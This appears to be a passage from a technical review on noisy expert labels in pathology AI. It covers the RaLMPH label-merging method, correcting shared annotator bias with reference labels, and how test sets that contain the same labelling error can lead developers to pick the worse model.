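Hong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *RaLMPH*, allow for a pathologist being reliable on one kind of slide and less so on another. Six experts each divided 100% among seven types of polyp or similar lesion for 698 slides of colon tissue. The method turns their answers into one soft label per slide:

1. Use an existing AI model to summarise each slide as a list of numbers, so that similar slides have similar lists.
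2. Measure the distance between slides, and increase it where the experts disagree and the summary is unstable. Ambiguous slides then have less influence on others.
3. Find the ten nearest slides and rank the experts by how closely their answers there match the average of all six.
4. Estimate a second label from the best of these neighbours, giving more weight to closer slides and higher-ranked experts.
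5. Mix this estimate with the average of the experts' answers for the slide itself. The more they agree, the more weight their own average gets.

The published formula limits the mixing. When three experts choose one type for a slide and three choose another, their average still gets at least 85% of the weight, so the result is close to an ordinary soft label.

Hong and colleagues tested the labels with two classifiers on another 684 slides whose diagnoses experts had agreed on, and the gains were modest.

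| Training labels | Accuracy, TransMIL classifier | Accuracy, DTFD-MIL classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| Soft labels | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| RaLMPH | 62.7% | 71.8% |

They report no statistically significant improvement on these slides. The significant improvements came from two public datasets with simulated experts. The software drew each expert's errors separately, so the simulation did not include the kind of error that annotators share.

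RaLMPH would preserve an error that all six experts share, because it treats their agreement as a sign of reliability and keeps the label almost unchanged. An expert who avoided the mistake on similar slides would be further from the average there, so the method would rank that expert lower.

### Correcting a bias with outside labels

Correcting a bias in labels requires some labels without that bias. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) describes correction as almost impossible without any reference, and uses a small set of carefully made outlines to estimate the error in the others. One carefully outlined image was enough in its experiments, which assumed that the errors followed a simple pattern along the outlines.

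Reliable labels can also be added at the end of training. Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *Good Enough?*, trained models to outline organs on CT scans using labels made by other software. Models used without further training performed poorly if those labels were poor. But after further training on a separate set of high-quality labels, the quality of the earlier labels hardly mattered. If this also holds for pathology, a project could train first on a large set of imperfect labels and save its independently checked ones for the final stage.

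### Test sets that contain the same error

In these experiments the researchers knew which labels they had altered, but people running an annotation project usually don't know which of their labels are wrong. They often create the test set by setting aside some of their own labelled images at random, so any habit the annotators share will also affect the test labels.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 cells contains 300 tumour cells, 600 plainly benign cells and 100 benign look-alikes that all the annotators label as tumour. One model has learned this mistake from its training labels. Another, trained on corrected labels, classifies the look-alikes as benign. Both models misclassify 2% of the other 900 cells.

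| | Model that copies the mistake | Model trained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the annotators' test labels | 98.2% | 88.2% |
| Is correct | 88.2% | 98.2% |

A developer who trusted the test would choose the worse model. Collecting more test images from the same annotators would make the two models' scores more precise without changing their order. Testing on slides from another hospital wouldn't help either if the same people labelled them. The mitotic figure detectors trained on H&E labels also scored lower when the test labels came from annotators who had seen the PHH3 stain.

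Software that looks for suspicious labels is unlikely to find look-alike cells that annotators consistently mislabel, because the model has learned to predict those wrong labels. Finding them requires comparison with labels that have a different source of error, such as labels from a marker stain or from pathologists trained elsewhere. A small random sample can be enough, but it has to include cells on which the original annotators were unanimous. If a shared mistake affects 10% of the cells, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 2%, the sample needs about 150 cells.
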